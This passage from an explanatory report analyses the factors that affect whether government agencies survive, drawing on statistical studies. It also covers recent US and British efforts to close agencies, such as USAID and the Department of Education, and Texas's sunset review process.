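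Kaufman had found no difference between the two kinds of agency, but his sample may have been too small. A test based on 27 deaths has at best an even chance of detecting a halving of the risk. Later evidence from the United States supports Lewis. Boin and colleagues studied 142 independent agencies and ranked their legal origins, with an act of Congress highest, followed by a reorganization plan, an executive order and a departmental order. Each step down multiplied the hazard rate by about 1.57, so an agency based on an executive order faced about 2.5 times the risk of one based on an act. The pattern may not hold everywhere. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018) note in *Explaining the survival of public organizations* that MacCarthaigh contests it in research on Irish state agencies.

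Founders can also plan for an agency to close. Temporary agencies in Lewis's data had about 3.7 times the hazard rate of others. They included agencies created for a single task or emergency, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold the assets of failed savings and loan associations. Much of the higher rate therefore reflects agencies that ended when their founders expected them to. Among the independent agencies, a fixed end date, budget or goal in the founding terms multiplied the risk of termination by 2.5 to 2.8.

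### Insulation from the president

Congress often tries to limit the president's control over an agency. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate the nation's waterways because he thought transportation should be "no political football". As president a decade later, he complained that transport policy was fragmented and came to support a single department.

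Legislators insulate an agency because they fear losing power, but this protection seems flawed, since opponents who win power can change the law that insulates it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, argues that insulated agencies last because Congress has less reason to close them. If a president can't redirect an agency, its policies stay close to what the Congress that created it wanted. Later Congresses tend to find these policies acceptable because the views of the median member of Congress change more slowly than those of successive presidents.

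To test whether insulated agencies live longer, Lewis modeled the logarithm of an agency's lifespan as a normal distribution. The chance of surviving to age *t* is

$$S(t)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{1.39}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is 2.26 plus the coefficients for the agency's features. A coefficient β multiplies the typical lifespan by *e* to the power β.

| Feature | Coefficient | Lifespan multiplied by |
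|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Excluded from presidents' reorganization plans | 2.45 | 11.6 |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limit on appointees from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| Regulates | 0.94 | 2.6 |

Under this model, half of the agencies with none of these features would close within about 10 years, and 12 percent would last 50 years. Creating an agency by statute raises the median lifespan to about 16 years and the share lasting 50 years to 20 percent. If Congress puts a commission in charge of the statutory agency without adding other protections, the median falls to about 8 years. Adding fixed terms and a limit on appointees from one party raises it to about 38 years, and 43 percent of such commissions would last 50 years. A commission's durability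 therefore seems to come from the rules about its members. Lewis suggests that commissions without such rules are easy targets because of their reputation for being slow and inefficient.

Some of these estimates are much weaker than others. The factor of 11.6 for agencies excluded from reorganization plans is unreliable because only one of them ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The agencies exempt from budget review, which include Amtrak, the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Election Commission, differ from ordinary bureaus in many other ways.

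Fixed terms and party limits matter most for Lewis's explanation, because they don't make an agency legally harder to close. If they lengthen its life, it is more likely because Congress likes the agency's policies. But the estimate for fixed terms is only weakly significant, and it is not significant when Lewis allows for correlated errors. Only 23 agencies had party limits. Lewis also had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed that insulated agencies stay closer to Congress's wishes. His results show fairly clearly that insulated agencies lasted longer, but they give much less support to his explanation of why.

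### Budgets and perceived size

In Lewis's 2002 data, larger agencies were not significantly less likely to be closed, even though they have more employees and more people who depend on them. Having a separate line in the federal budget, a rough sign of size, reduced the hazard rate of termination by only about 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. Among the 247 agencies for which Lewis had budgets at creation, a budget ten times as large went with a hazard rate only 7 percent lower, which was also not significant.

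Size looks far more important in the study of independent agencies, where Boin and colleagues found that the quarter with the smallest budgets had more than three times the hazard rate of the rest. They used budgets from throughout each agency's life, while Lewis used its starting budget. A small budget in their data could therefore be an early sign of closure as well as a cause, since Congress may cut an agency's money for years before ending it. A large starting budget may give an agency little protection if later legislatures can cut it.

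Corbett and Howard argue in *Why perceived size matters for agency termination* (2017) that what matters is how large an agency seems to the people who decide its future, and that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Their case is AusAID, Australia's aid agency, which went through repeated cuts and reorganizations. It began in December 1973 and lost its independence on October 31, 2013, when the government merged it into the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Devpolicy predicted in *Felled before forty* (2013) that within months AusAID would no longer exist even as a separate part of the department. A single case can show how beliefs about size entered the decision, but not how much they usually matter compared with an agency's actual budget.

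### Design effects that change with age

Lewis modeled each feature as giving an agency the same protection throughout its life. Boin and colleagues tested this assumption on the 63 New Deal organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. All 63 began under the same president, the same party's control of Congress, and the same economic crisis, which removes many of the differences that complicate Lewis's comparison.

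The 25 organizations created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, and the eight created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5. Once the researchers controlled for other features and for political conditions, neither group differed significantly from the rest. The organizations created by law were still an estimated two-thirds or so as likely to close at any given time as those created by order, but with so few organizations this could be chance. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the study as confirming that statutes protect agencies. The 11 organizations with a planned end date didn't close significantly faster than the others. Boin and colleagues speculate that opponents may not bother to attack a body that is due to close anyway.

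Two other features had effects that reversed over time. One was having a board or commission in charge, and the other was independence, meaning that the organization was not part of an existing one. For each, the hazard rate at age *t* is multiplied by

$$e^{b}\,t^{\,c}$$

with *b* = 3.45 and *c* = −1.85 for a board, and *b* = 1.99 and *c* = −1.17 for independence.

| Age of the organization | Hazard rate multiplied by, with a board | Hazard rate multiplied by, if independent |
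|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 20 years | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Having a board raised an agency's risk of termination until the agency was about six and a half years old, and lowered it after that. Independence followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years.

Several of the boards that closed early had one narrow job, such as the National Steel Labor Relations Board and the Textile Labor Relations Board, which both lasted from 1934 to 1937. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, founded in 1934 as permanent regulators, still exist. As the narrow boards closed, the risk for boards as a group would have fallen even if no single board became safer with age. This could explain the pattern more simply than the idea that a board needs time to become useful to an agency.

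The early closures are also weak evidence about whether an agency's setup protects it from political opponents. About 54 percent of the organizations closed within 12 years, before any Republican president or Congress had taken office. Roosevelt, Truman and their allies in Congress closed bodies that their own party had created, often because the emergency had passed.

The results on distance from the president are contradictory. Boin and colleagues placed organizations on a five-point scale, from the president's executive office to government corporations and bodies outside the executive branch. On this scale, greater distance raised the risk of termination for about the first four years and lowered it afterward. When they grouped the scale into broader categories, distance lowered the risk until organizations were about 14 years old and then raised it. Because the direction of the effect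 depends on how the scale is grouped, these results are a poor basis for designing an agency.

### Changing the mission

Boin and colleagues concluded from the New Deal cases that no combination of features guarantees survival, and that founders should instead design agencies that can adapt. They then used the 142 independent agencies to test whether adaptation helps. They recorded a mission change whenever a purpose appeared in or disappeared from an agency's entry in the annual *United States Government Manual*. Forty-two agencies never changed their missions, and 13 changed them at least 20 times.

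Adding or removing purposes made no significant difference to survival overall, but the timing seemed to matter a great deal. An agency that changed its mission one year before a new law affecting it had about seven times the usual hazard rate, and one that did so two years before had four times the usual rate. An agency that changed its mission two years after the law had only about an eighth of the usual rate. Boin and colleagues suggest that an agency that changes without orders attracts political attention and looks as if it has problems, so it does better to wait for legislators to act and then follow their instructions.

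The threat of closure could also cause the change in mission, because leaders who know that Congress is losing patience may try to save the agency by changing its mission. If that fails, the change will appear in the data just before the closure, even though it didn't cause the closure. And if the new laws included those that closed agencies, part of the result would be automatic.

The study also rests on very few closures. Its published averages and correlations imply that only about five agencies closed in years counted as following an early change, and about one in years counted as following a late change. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues report similar results, but they used the same agencies, so their study is not independent confirmation. The evidence is too weak to advise an agency's leaders against changing its mission before Congress acts.

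### Crowding by other agencies

An agency's prospects may also depend on how many other agencies exist, an idea Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues took from research on businesses. The first restaurants in a suburb can help one another by showing that there is demand. But the suburb can support only so many, and beyond that number each new restaurant makes it more likely that another will close. Federal agencies similarly compete for money and political support.

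The number of independent agencies ranged from 47 to 75 between 1935 and 2011. With *D* agencies in existence, the model multiplies each agency's hazard rate by a factor proportional to

$$e^{-0.62D+0.0047D^2}$$

The hazard rate is lowest when the number of agencies, *D*, is 0.62 / (2 × 0.0047), or about 66. An increase from 70 agencies to 75 raises the rate by roughly a third. Agencies founded in crowded years also had a higher risk of termination for as long as they existed, with ten more agencies at the time of founding raising the rate by about 20 percent.

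Crowding raised the risk of termination almost entirely after the president in office when an agency was created had left. The researchers suggest that this president shields new agencies, which then have to compete after the president leaves, before they have built up a reputation or allies. They estimate that, from then on, an increase from 70 agencies to 75 multiplies the hazard rate by 23. This figure is not credible because it depends on a coefficient rounded to 0.03. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.035, which gives a multiplier anywhere from less than 1 to about 900.

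The broader finding also rests largely on comparing the decades after 1973 with those before, because the number of agencies reached 66 that year and never fell below that level again. The model allows for wars and federal revenue, but other changes in American politics after 1973 could be mistaken for an effect of crowding. The earlier finding that closures rise when governments create more agencies fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if new agencies were simply replacing old ones.

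### Do statutes protect agencies, or do popular agencies get statutes?

Founders don't choose an agency's design at random, which weakens all of these comparisons. Congress may be more willing to pass a statute for an agency that already has broad support, and that support could protect the agency whatever its legal basis.

Imagine 200 new agencies, half with strong support and a 2 percent risk of closing each year, and half with weak support and a 6 percent risk. A statute makes no difference to either group. Congress gives statutes to 80 of the well-supported agencies and 20 of the others. In the first year, the average risk is

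$$0.8\times 2\%+0.2\times 6\%=2.8\%$$

for agencies with a statute and 5.2 percent for those without. The ratio is 0.54, close to Lewis's 0.48, although the statutes did nothing. It takes strong sorting to produce such a large gap. If Congress had given statutes to 60 of the well-supported agencies and 40 of the others, the ratio would be 0.82.

Lewis anticipated this objection in his 2004 study. He controlled for whether an agency regulated, sold services or judged disputes, and for whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress when it began. In a Cox model with these controls and the other insulating features, agencies created by statute still had 54 percent of the hazard rate of other agencies. But he acknowledged that the ideal control would be the strength of an agency's support among its clients, which he had no measure of. Boin and colleagues did not measure political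 support in their adaptation study either.

Greasley and Hanretty found that public bodies with executive duties and non-ministerial departments, which have a basis in law and no minister at their head, lasted longer than other kinds of British agency. They point out that a government's reason for creating an agency affects both its structure and its chance of survival, so the difference may not be due to legal form alone. These longer-lasting bodies also tend to be bigger and costlier to close, and the researchers had no reliable figures on staff or spending to separate the effect of size from that of legal form.

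Selection can also hide a real effect. If legislators give the strongest protections to agencies they expect opponents to attack, those agencies start with a higher risk of termination, and a simple comparison understates the protections' effect. Lewis's account of insulation implies some selection of this kind, because it holds that Congress insulates agencies when it expects to disagree with presidents.

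A statute must give an agency some protection, because the president can't close the agency by order and has to persuade Congress instead. But this effect is hard to find in the data. Lewis tested whether statutes protected agencies more under Republican presidents, who might want to shrink the government by closing the agencies that were easiest to close. The protection was slightly weaker in those years, though the difference was not significant.

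Lewis classified agencies by how they began, so his results don't show what happens when an existing agency gains a statute, as the US AI testing body would under the bills to put it into law. A better test would follow agencies whose legal basis changed after they were founded. After the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling, Congress ratified the old reorganization plans, which gave many agencies a firmer legal basis at once, whether or not each had strong support. Researchers could compare how often those agencies closed before and after ratification. They would have to allow for the fact that the president's power to submit new plans ended in 1984, which made other agencies harder to close too.

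## Do closure drives and scheduled reviews succeed?

New governments sometimes announce that they will close a list of agencies. These drives are useful to study because they leave a record of failed attempts, which are missing from counts of closures. American agencies usually survived such drives until 2025, whereas British governments have closed most of the bodies they listed.

### The Republican Congress of 1995

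The Republicans who took control of Congress in January 1995 wanted to abolish three cabinet departments. They abolished none of the three but had more success with smaller agencies, several of which Lewis cites as evidence that closure is possible.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Departments of Commerce, Education and Energy | All three survived |
| Bureau of Mines | Closed |
| National Biological Service | Absorbed by the US Geological Survey |
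| US Geological Survey | Survived |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Closed; a new board took its remaining duties |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Closed |

The agencies that closed had few powerful defenders. Congress had been deregulating trucking and railroads since 1980, so the Interstate Commerce Commission had little left to do. The Office of Technology Assessment had a budget of about $22 million and provided advice on science only to Congress.

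The table makes the drive look more successful than it was, because the small agencies people remember from 1995 are mostly the ones that closed. House Speaker Newt Gingrich also wanted to stop funding the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and the National Endowment for the Arts. Both survived, though the endowment lost about two-fifths of its budget. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, closed when Congress stopped funding it in 1995, but it reopened in 2010.

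### The budgets of 2017 to 2020

In March 2017, President Trump's first budget outline proposed ending federal funding for 19 independent agencies, including the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the US Institute of Peace, the Legal Services Corporation and the Chemical Safety Board. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress for the next 21 months, and Trump's later budgets repeated most of the proposals. Congress kept funding 18 of the 19 agencies throughout his first term.

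The exception was the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, which financed and insured American investments in poorer countries. Trump's first budget had proposed ending this work, but he changed his mind. In 2018 he signed a law that replaced the agency with a larger one, the US International Development Finance Corporation, and roughly doubled the lending limit to $60 billion. A researcher could count this as a termination, even though the government expanded the work.

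One ending in four years is about what chance would produce. Independent agencies have ended at a rate of about 1.5 percent a year, so the expected number among 19 agencies over four years is

$$19\,(1-0.985^{4})\approx 1.1$$

The list therefore provides no evidence that a president's proposal to end an agency's funding raises its risk of termination. But the list is too short to rule out a moderate effect. Even if the proposals had doubled the risk, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no more than one termination.

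### The US Agency for International Development

Trump returned to office in January 2025, again with Republican majorities in both chambers. In his first term he had asked Congress to stop funding agencies. This time his officials began by removing staff and canceling contracts, and sought Congress's approval later.

Their first large target was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American civilian foreign aid. The secretary of state set it up in 1961 on President Kennedy's order, and Congress established it in law as an independent agency in 1998. Congress also gave President Clinton temporary power to reorganize it, but he left it independent and the power expired in 1999. Since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USAID Under the Trump Administration* (2025), a president has needed Congress's permission to abolish, move or merge it.

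On January 20, 2025, Trump paused nearly all foreign aid for 90 days. On February 3, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was USAID's acting administrator, and officials told the agency's staff to stay away from headquarters. The State Department later told Congress it would take over some of USAID's functions by July 1, Good Morning America reported. By that summer, officials had fired nearly all of the agency's employees and ended thousands of programs, according to ProPublica, which also reported that many people died after payments for food and medicine stopped.

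Part of USAID's work continued at the State Department, which was running 1,504 former USAID programs and awards in September 2025, according to the State Department OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of State's Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026). The government had committed $51.5 billion to these awards over their lifetimes but had already paid out about $41 billion. Officials told the inspector general that they lacked staff, training and access to the old computer systems, and 113 of the awards had no bureau in charge. In March 2026 the department announced a new disaster relief bureau with just over 200 direct employees, about a third of the number who had done the same work at USAID, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Reorganizes Foreign Aid at Fraction of USAID's Size* (2026).

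Congress refused the administration's request for permission to close USAID, so the agency remained in law. Congress also set out in detail how the State Department should spend foreign aid. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculated that the spending law of February 3, 2026 cut the total for diplomacy, aid and related programs by only 3.5 percent. But the same law moved most humanitarian aid into a new State Department account. The USGLC, a coalition that campaigns for foreign aid, describes this change as reflecting USAID's dissolution.

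Officials have been slow to spend the money. An advocacy group founded by former USAID employees calculated that by the end of March 2026 the administration had committed only $190 million of the more than $9 billion Congress had provided for global health the year before. The State Department disputes this and told ProPublica that it had approved more than $7.5 billion in spending.

In 2025 the administration also canceled about $13 billion in foreign aid, partly through what its budget director, Russell Vought, calls a "pocket rescission". Under a 1974 law, a president can ask Congress to cancel money and withhold it for 45 days while Congress decides. If the president asks near the end of the fiscal year, the money expires before the 45 days are up, even if Congress does nothing. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, considers this illegal. In an emergency order, the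 Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead without deciding whether it was lawful.

Other court rulings have also left the main question open. In March 2025 an appeals court lifted an order barring the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, from USAID. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the court found Musk had acted as an adviser to Trump and suggested that any separation-of-powers claim should be brought against the administration. In August another appeals court ruled 2–1 that aid groups had no standing to challenge the funding cuts, according to ABC News' *Appeals court ruling will let Trump administration cut billions in foreign aid* (2025).

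Several cases were still pending in 2026. A Maryland court let lawyers question Musk under oath in a class action over the shutdown, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' side. At an April hearing, at least two appeals judges seemed to doubt a ruling that barred a union and the charity Oxfam from suing in district court, according to Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, et al v. Donald Trump, et al*. Another judge let 15 claims proceed against the mass cancellation of aid contracts, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*.

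USAID is a clear case of de facto termination. PolicyRisk's *Status of AID* shows that the section of the US Code establishing the agency was still in force in April 2026. But in June, an official from the White House budget office was performing the administrator's duties and overseeing the agency's closing.

Closing USAID has also been expensive. In April 2026 the budget office told Congress that it was setting aside $19 billion for severance fees and other costs of the canceled programs, though it expected to need much less. Congress had provided $3.2 billion of this for global health and development. In a letter, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked whether litigation could push the total above $19 billion, and what would happen to the 31 properties still on the agency's books. Carpenter and Lewis assumed in their model that closing an agency costs money at the start, and USAID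 is an extreme example.

### The Department of Education

In March 2025 the Trump administration cut the Education Department's workforce roughly in half. Trump then signed an order telling Linda McMahon, the education secretary, to do everything needed to help close the department. According to Education Week (2025), a federal judge ordered the department on May 22 to reinstate about 1,400 employees and stop carrying out the order. On July 14 the Supreme Court allowed the layoffs to go ahead while the lower courts considered whether they were legal, K-12 Dive reported.

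McMahon has since used interagency agreements, under which another department runs a program while Education keeps formal responsibility for it. The Labor Department took over managing about $28 billion in school grants, and the Treasury took on student loans. In June 2026 the department announced that Health and Human Services would administer special education programs and that the Justice Department would enforce civil rights in schools. These moves followed ten earlier agreements, according to *Trump administration further guts U.S. Education Department* (Miranda, 2026).

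The agreements may be lawful only if the Education Department still performs the duties Congress assigned to it. A February 2026 Congressional Research Service report, summarized by K-12 Dive, found that the law the department relies on does not allow it to transfer statutory functions. The report called it "unclear" whether the agreements do so, because that may depend on which tasks each department performs. School districts, unions and a disability rights group have challenged the agreements in court.

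Education Week (2026) reported that McMahon planned to use the transfers to persuade skeptical lawmakers to abolish the department. She said she will ask Congress to make the transfers permanent if they work well (Washington Examiner, *Education Department shifts key responsibilities out of agency*). Lawmakers have so far been reluctant. They increased the department's funding for fiscal 2026, but the department said this did not stop it from working with other agencies (Federal News Network, *Congress fully funded Education Dept, but it’s moving ahead with reassigning employees*, 2026). A nonbinding statement attached to the spending law condemned the transfers, but the law itself did not forbid them.

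By mid-2026 the department was also hiring 380 workers for its student aid office, and Congress had made no progress toward abolishing the department, according to *Despite new hiring, Education Department responsibilities continue to shrink* (Oyer, 2026). In July the reorganization met resistance from both parties, and lawmakers pressed the department to disclose its cost, according to *Education reorganization faces bipartisan pushback, as lawmakers push to disclose price tag* (Heckman, 2026).

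The transfers may also have made the department's work less efficient. WXXI News' *The Education Dept. hasn't been dismantled. It's become more inefficient, staff say* (2026), which draws on interviews with five employees, reports that the changes made the work more complex, at an unknown cost to taxpayers. The sample is small, but lawmakers had warned of the same problem in their statement.

In September, Democrats who expected to do well in the midterm elections set out plans to keep the Education Department open (Heckman, 2026, *Education Department shutdown plans face a new hurdle*). Their victory in November makes a law abolishing the department less likely. It was still operating that month, as Lindsey Burke, an official who had helped plan its dismantling, prepared to leave (Klein, 2026, *An Architect of the Ed. Dept.'s Dismantling Will Leave the Agency*).

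### Public broadcasting and the Institute of Peace

Congress itself ended the work of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit it created in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. In May 2025 Trump ordered the corporation to stop funding NPR and PBS. He then asked Congress to cancel the corporation's federal funding for the next two years, about $1.1 billion. Both chambers narrowly approved the request in July. The Senate needed only a simple majority because opponents can't block such a request with a filibuster.

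The corporation announced in August that it would wind down, and most of its staff had left by the end of September. Its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. Congress had used its ordinary power over spending, as it did when it closed the Bureau of Mines, and had not repealed the 1967 law.

Congress founded the US Institute of Peace in 1984 to study and help resolve foreign conflicts. In February 2025 Trump ordered the institute to shrink to the minimum the law required. In March the White House removed most of its board, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency entered its headquarters with police help, and its new leaders dismissed nearly all of its staff.

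A federal judge ruled in May that the takeover was unlawful, and the institute's former leaders returned to the building. But an appeals court suspended the ruling in June, and the new leaders dismissed the staff again in July. In December 2025 the State Department added Trump's name to the institute's. The institute had survived his first-term budgets, but by the end of 2025 it had little left beyond its legal existence.

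| Body | What Congress did | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| USAID | Refused to abolish it, but moved most humanitarian money to the State Department | Exists in law; nearly all staff gone |
| Department of Education | Raised its funding and did not forbid transfers of its work | Open, with other departments running many of its programs |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | Canceled its federal money | Board voted to dissolve it |
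| US Institute of Peace | Did not vote to abolish it | Renamed; nearly all staff dismissed in 2025 |

### Do these closures fit the older findings?

Lewis found that agencies face the greatest risk of termination when one party has replaced the other in both the White House and Congress. The Education Department and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting fit this pattern, since Democrats held both branches when Congress created them. USAID also fits if its creation is dated to 1961, though a Republican Congress passed the 1998 law that protects it.

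The Institute of Peace doesn't fit Lewis's pattern. It opened under Ronald Reagan, so by Lewis's method it would count as facing a president from a friendly party in 2025. The method relies on party labels, which don't reflect how much a party's goals can change in 40 years.

Unified government also can't explain why Trump's second attempt went further than his first. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress in both 2017 and 2025, and Trump targeted the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and the Institute of Peace both times. The clearest difference is that officials waited for Congress to act in 2017, while in 2025 they emptied agencies before Congress or the courts had decided.

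Unified government may still have helped the administration dismantle USAID in 2025. ProPublica reports that lawmakers did little to stop it, and a Congress under Democratic control might have resisted more. If so, a majority from the president's party can help close an agency without passing a law, by not defending it.

The four bodies were also much older than the agencies that usually close. Each had existed for at least 40 years, but in Lewis's data the risk of closure peaks between about 5 and 12 years. Among established independent agencies, the risk was at most about 1 percent a year. Lewis's model implies that the risk is 2.8 times as high after control passes fully from the founders' party to the other. Even with that increase, the annual risk would stay below 3 percent. Four closure drives of this depth within a year are therefore hard to reconcile with the older record.

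Other, less well-known targets fared better. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to reduce the Institute of Museum and Library Services and several other small agencies to the minimum required by law. A federal judge in Rhode Island ruled in November that dismantling the institute and three other agencies was unlawful, and the institute restored its canceled grants in December.

### Is closing a statutory agency without a statute new?

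President Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973, but a court stopped him within months.

The executive branch got further in 2025 than it had before. Higher courts repeatedly let layoffs and cuts continue while the cases went on. None of the rulings on USAID or the Education Department established that a president may abolish an agency that Congress created. But a case can take years, and by then the employees who knew how to run a program will have found other jobs and the agency's partners will have closed their projects, so the program will be hard to restart even if a court orders it.

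In the older data, agencies created by statute closed less often than others, but those data count only formal terminations. USAID and the Education Department still exist in law, so both would count as survivors. A founding statute still protects an agency's legal existence, but since 2025 it has given much weaker protection to the agency's staff and programs, at least when the majority in Congress doesn't insist on enforcing it.

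### Britain after 2010

British governments have had more success with their lists. In October 2010 a new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats published a review of 901 public bodies. The government planned to abolish 192 and merge another 118 into 57. The *Public Bodies Act 2011* then let ministers abolish or merge many of these bodies by order, with Parliament's approval, a power similar to the one American presidents lost in 1984.

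By 2015 the government reported that it had abolished more than 190 bodies and merged more than 165 others into fewer than 70. A few of the targeted bodies survived after protests in Parliament or from the public. These included the Youth Justice Board and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics.

The cull was less exceptional than its size suggests. Greasley and Hanretty found that British public bodies ended at a rate of about 7.4 percent a year between 1985 and 2008, counting mergers. At that rate,

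$$1-(1-0.074)^{5}\approx 0.32$$

or 32 percent would have ended in any five years. The cull ended about 355 of the 901 bodies, or 39 percent, by the same rule. The two groups of bodies differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that much of what the government announced as a cull was the usual turnover.

Britain's executive agencies have turned over even faster. James and colleagues found that 109 of 153 (71 percent) ended within 23 years. Kuipers and colleagues suspect the share is this high because the definition used makes endings more likely to be recorded.

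### British closures since 2025

In March 2025 the Labour government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Department of Health and Social Care within about two years. NHS England is a statutory body, so ending it requires an act of Parliament. That month the government also announced plans to merge the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees card and bank payment networks, into the main financial regulator.

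In April the Cabinet Office told departments to justify keeping each of more than 300 public bodies, or else close it, merge it or take over its work. The government said in July that it would replace Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, with a single body covering more of the industry. In August it announced that the UK Space Agency would become part of the science department by April 2026 but keep its name.

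In each of these cases another public body takes over the work. Two of the targets regulate companies. The plans for them fit Greasley and Hanretty's argument about credibility, because ministers promised that other bodies would keep regulating payments and water.

### How a sunset review works

A sunset law schedules the decision to close or keep an agency before anyone knows which party will be in power. Texas has one of the best-known systems, which its legislature created in 1977. It now covers 134 bodies, and about 22 come up for review every two years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the steps:

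1. State law gives the agency an end date, usually 12 years after its last renewal.
2. About two years before that date, the agency submits a report on its own work and problems.
3. The commission's staff collect comments in confidence and examine whether the state still needs the agency, whether it duplicates others, and whether closing it would cost the state federal money. They publish their recommendations.
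4. The commission, made up of five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend.
5. The legislature considers a bill to continue the agency. If no bill becomes law, the agency closes, though it may have up to a year to finish its business.

Normally an agency continues if the legislature does nothing, so its opponents need a majority to close it. The last step of the sunset process instead requires the agency's supporters to win a majority to keep it open. The law exempts a few bodies from this step, including river authorities and agencies that the state constitution created. The commission can still review them, but they don't expire at the deadline.

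Making an agency end unless legislators renew it can matter a great deal. In 2025 Texas legislators let the Texas Lottery Commission end by not passing a bill to continue it. But they passed another law that moved the lottery and charity bingo to the state's licensing department, so both continued.

### What Texas reviews have produced

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives totals since 1977, but not the number of agencies that the legislature continued. Subtracting the number ended from the total gives an approximate count of those continued.

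| Outcome | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7 percent |
| Abolished, with functions transferred or merged | 54 | 9 percent |
| Continued (by subtraction) | About 507 | 84 percent |
| All reviews | 603 | 100 percent |

These are shares of reviews, not of agencies. The National Taxpayers Union describes the total as roughly 600 agencies, but Texas has reviewed many of the same agencies several times. An agency founded before 1977 could have gone through four reviews by now. If each review carried a 16 percent chance of ending, the chance of ending at some point in four reviews would be

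$$1-(1-0.16)^{4}\approx 0.50$$

So reviews that nearly always end in renewal could still close or merge half of the agencies over 48 years.

Spread over a 12-year cycle, these shares amount to a yearly risk of about 0.6 percent for outright abolition and 1.4 percent for all endings. The second figure is close to the 1.5 percent rate for independent federal agencies, which face no such reviews. Texas and federal agencies differ in many ways, so a fair test would compare similar state agencies with and without a sunset date. Still, the totals offer little evidence that scheduled reviews make closure much more common.

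Outright abolitions have also become rarer. A summary on the Oregon Legislature's website, whose financial estimates run to 2013, lists 37 Texas agencies abolished outright and 42 abolished with their functions transferred. That is about one outright abolition a year in the first 36 years, compared with only five in the next 12. The legislature may have abolished the weakest agencies first, as happens in any group whose members face different risks.

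The reviews change agencies more often than they end them. About 80 percent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. For example, a review of the state's alcohol regulator in 2018 and 2019 led the state to cut the number of license and permit types from 75 to 36. The commission estimates that its own work has produced $1.1 billion in savings and new revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985. That estimate includes gains from agencies that stayed open.

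Critics think the deadline creates problems. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that interest groups use sunset bills to enlarge government, because legislators feel they have to pass them. It recommends removing the rule that abolishes an agency unless legislators pass a law to renew it. The deadline can also threaten an agency that nobody wants to close. In 2017 the legislature finished its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

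### States that gave up on sunset laws

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. More than half the states had followed by 1983, according to a report from the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. Sunset laws appealed to people who wanted smaller government and to reformers who wanted legislatures to supervise agencies more closely.

About a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990. North Carolina dropped its system in 1981, after only a few years. Reviews took a lot of time from legislators and their staff, and seldom led to the closure of a large agency. Many states began with small licensing boards, such as those for barbers. Closing these boards would save little, and often the only people who came to the hearings were members of the profession, who usually wanted to keep the board.

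The states that kept scheduled reviews tended to use them more to supervise agencies than to close them. Texas gave the work to a permanent commission with its own staff, which spreads the reviews over 12 years. This may help explain why its system lasted, though states more enthusiastic about reviews may also have been more willing to pay for such a staff.

### A sunset law for the federal government

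A bill in the current Congress, the *Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act* (H.R. 489), would apply the Texas model to federal agencies. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*, which supports the bill, a bipartisan 13-member commission would review each agency at least once every 12 years, and an agency would end unless Congress voted to renew it. The bill will expire if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

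The commission would have a heavy workload. The White House budget office's inventory lists 3,963 federal programs, excluding defense and foreign aid. Reviewing each one once every 12 years would mean about 330 reviews a year, while Texas reviews about 11 agencies a year. The commission could review whole agencies instead, but it would then have less time to find out which of an agency's programs work.

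The bill would also change the effect of divided government. One powerful defender in either chamber or the White House can now usually save an agency. Under the bill, both chambers and the president would have to agree to renew it. Either chamber could end an agency by refusing to vote, and the president could end one with a veto unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override it.

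## What remains after an agency is closed?

When governments close an agency, they usually move its work elsewhere. The political scientist Mark Daniels made this point in 1997, and Lewis accepts it even though his own count shows how often agencies close. Brian Hogwood and Guy Peters call this policy succession.

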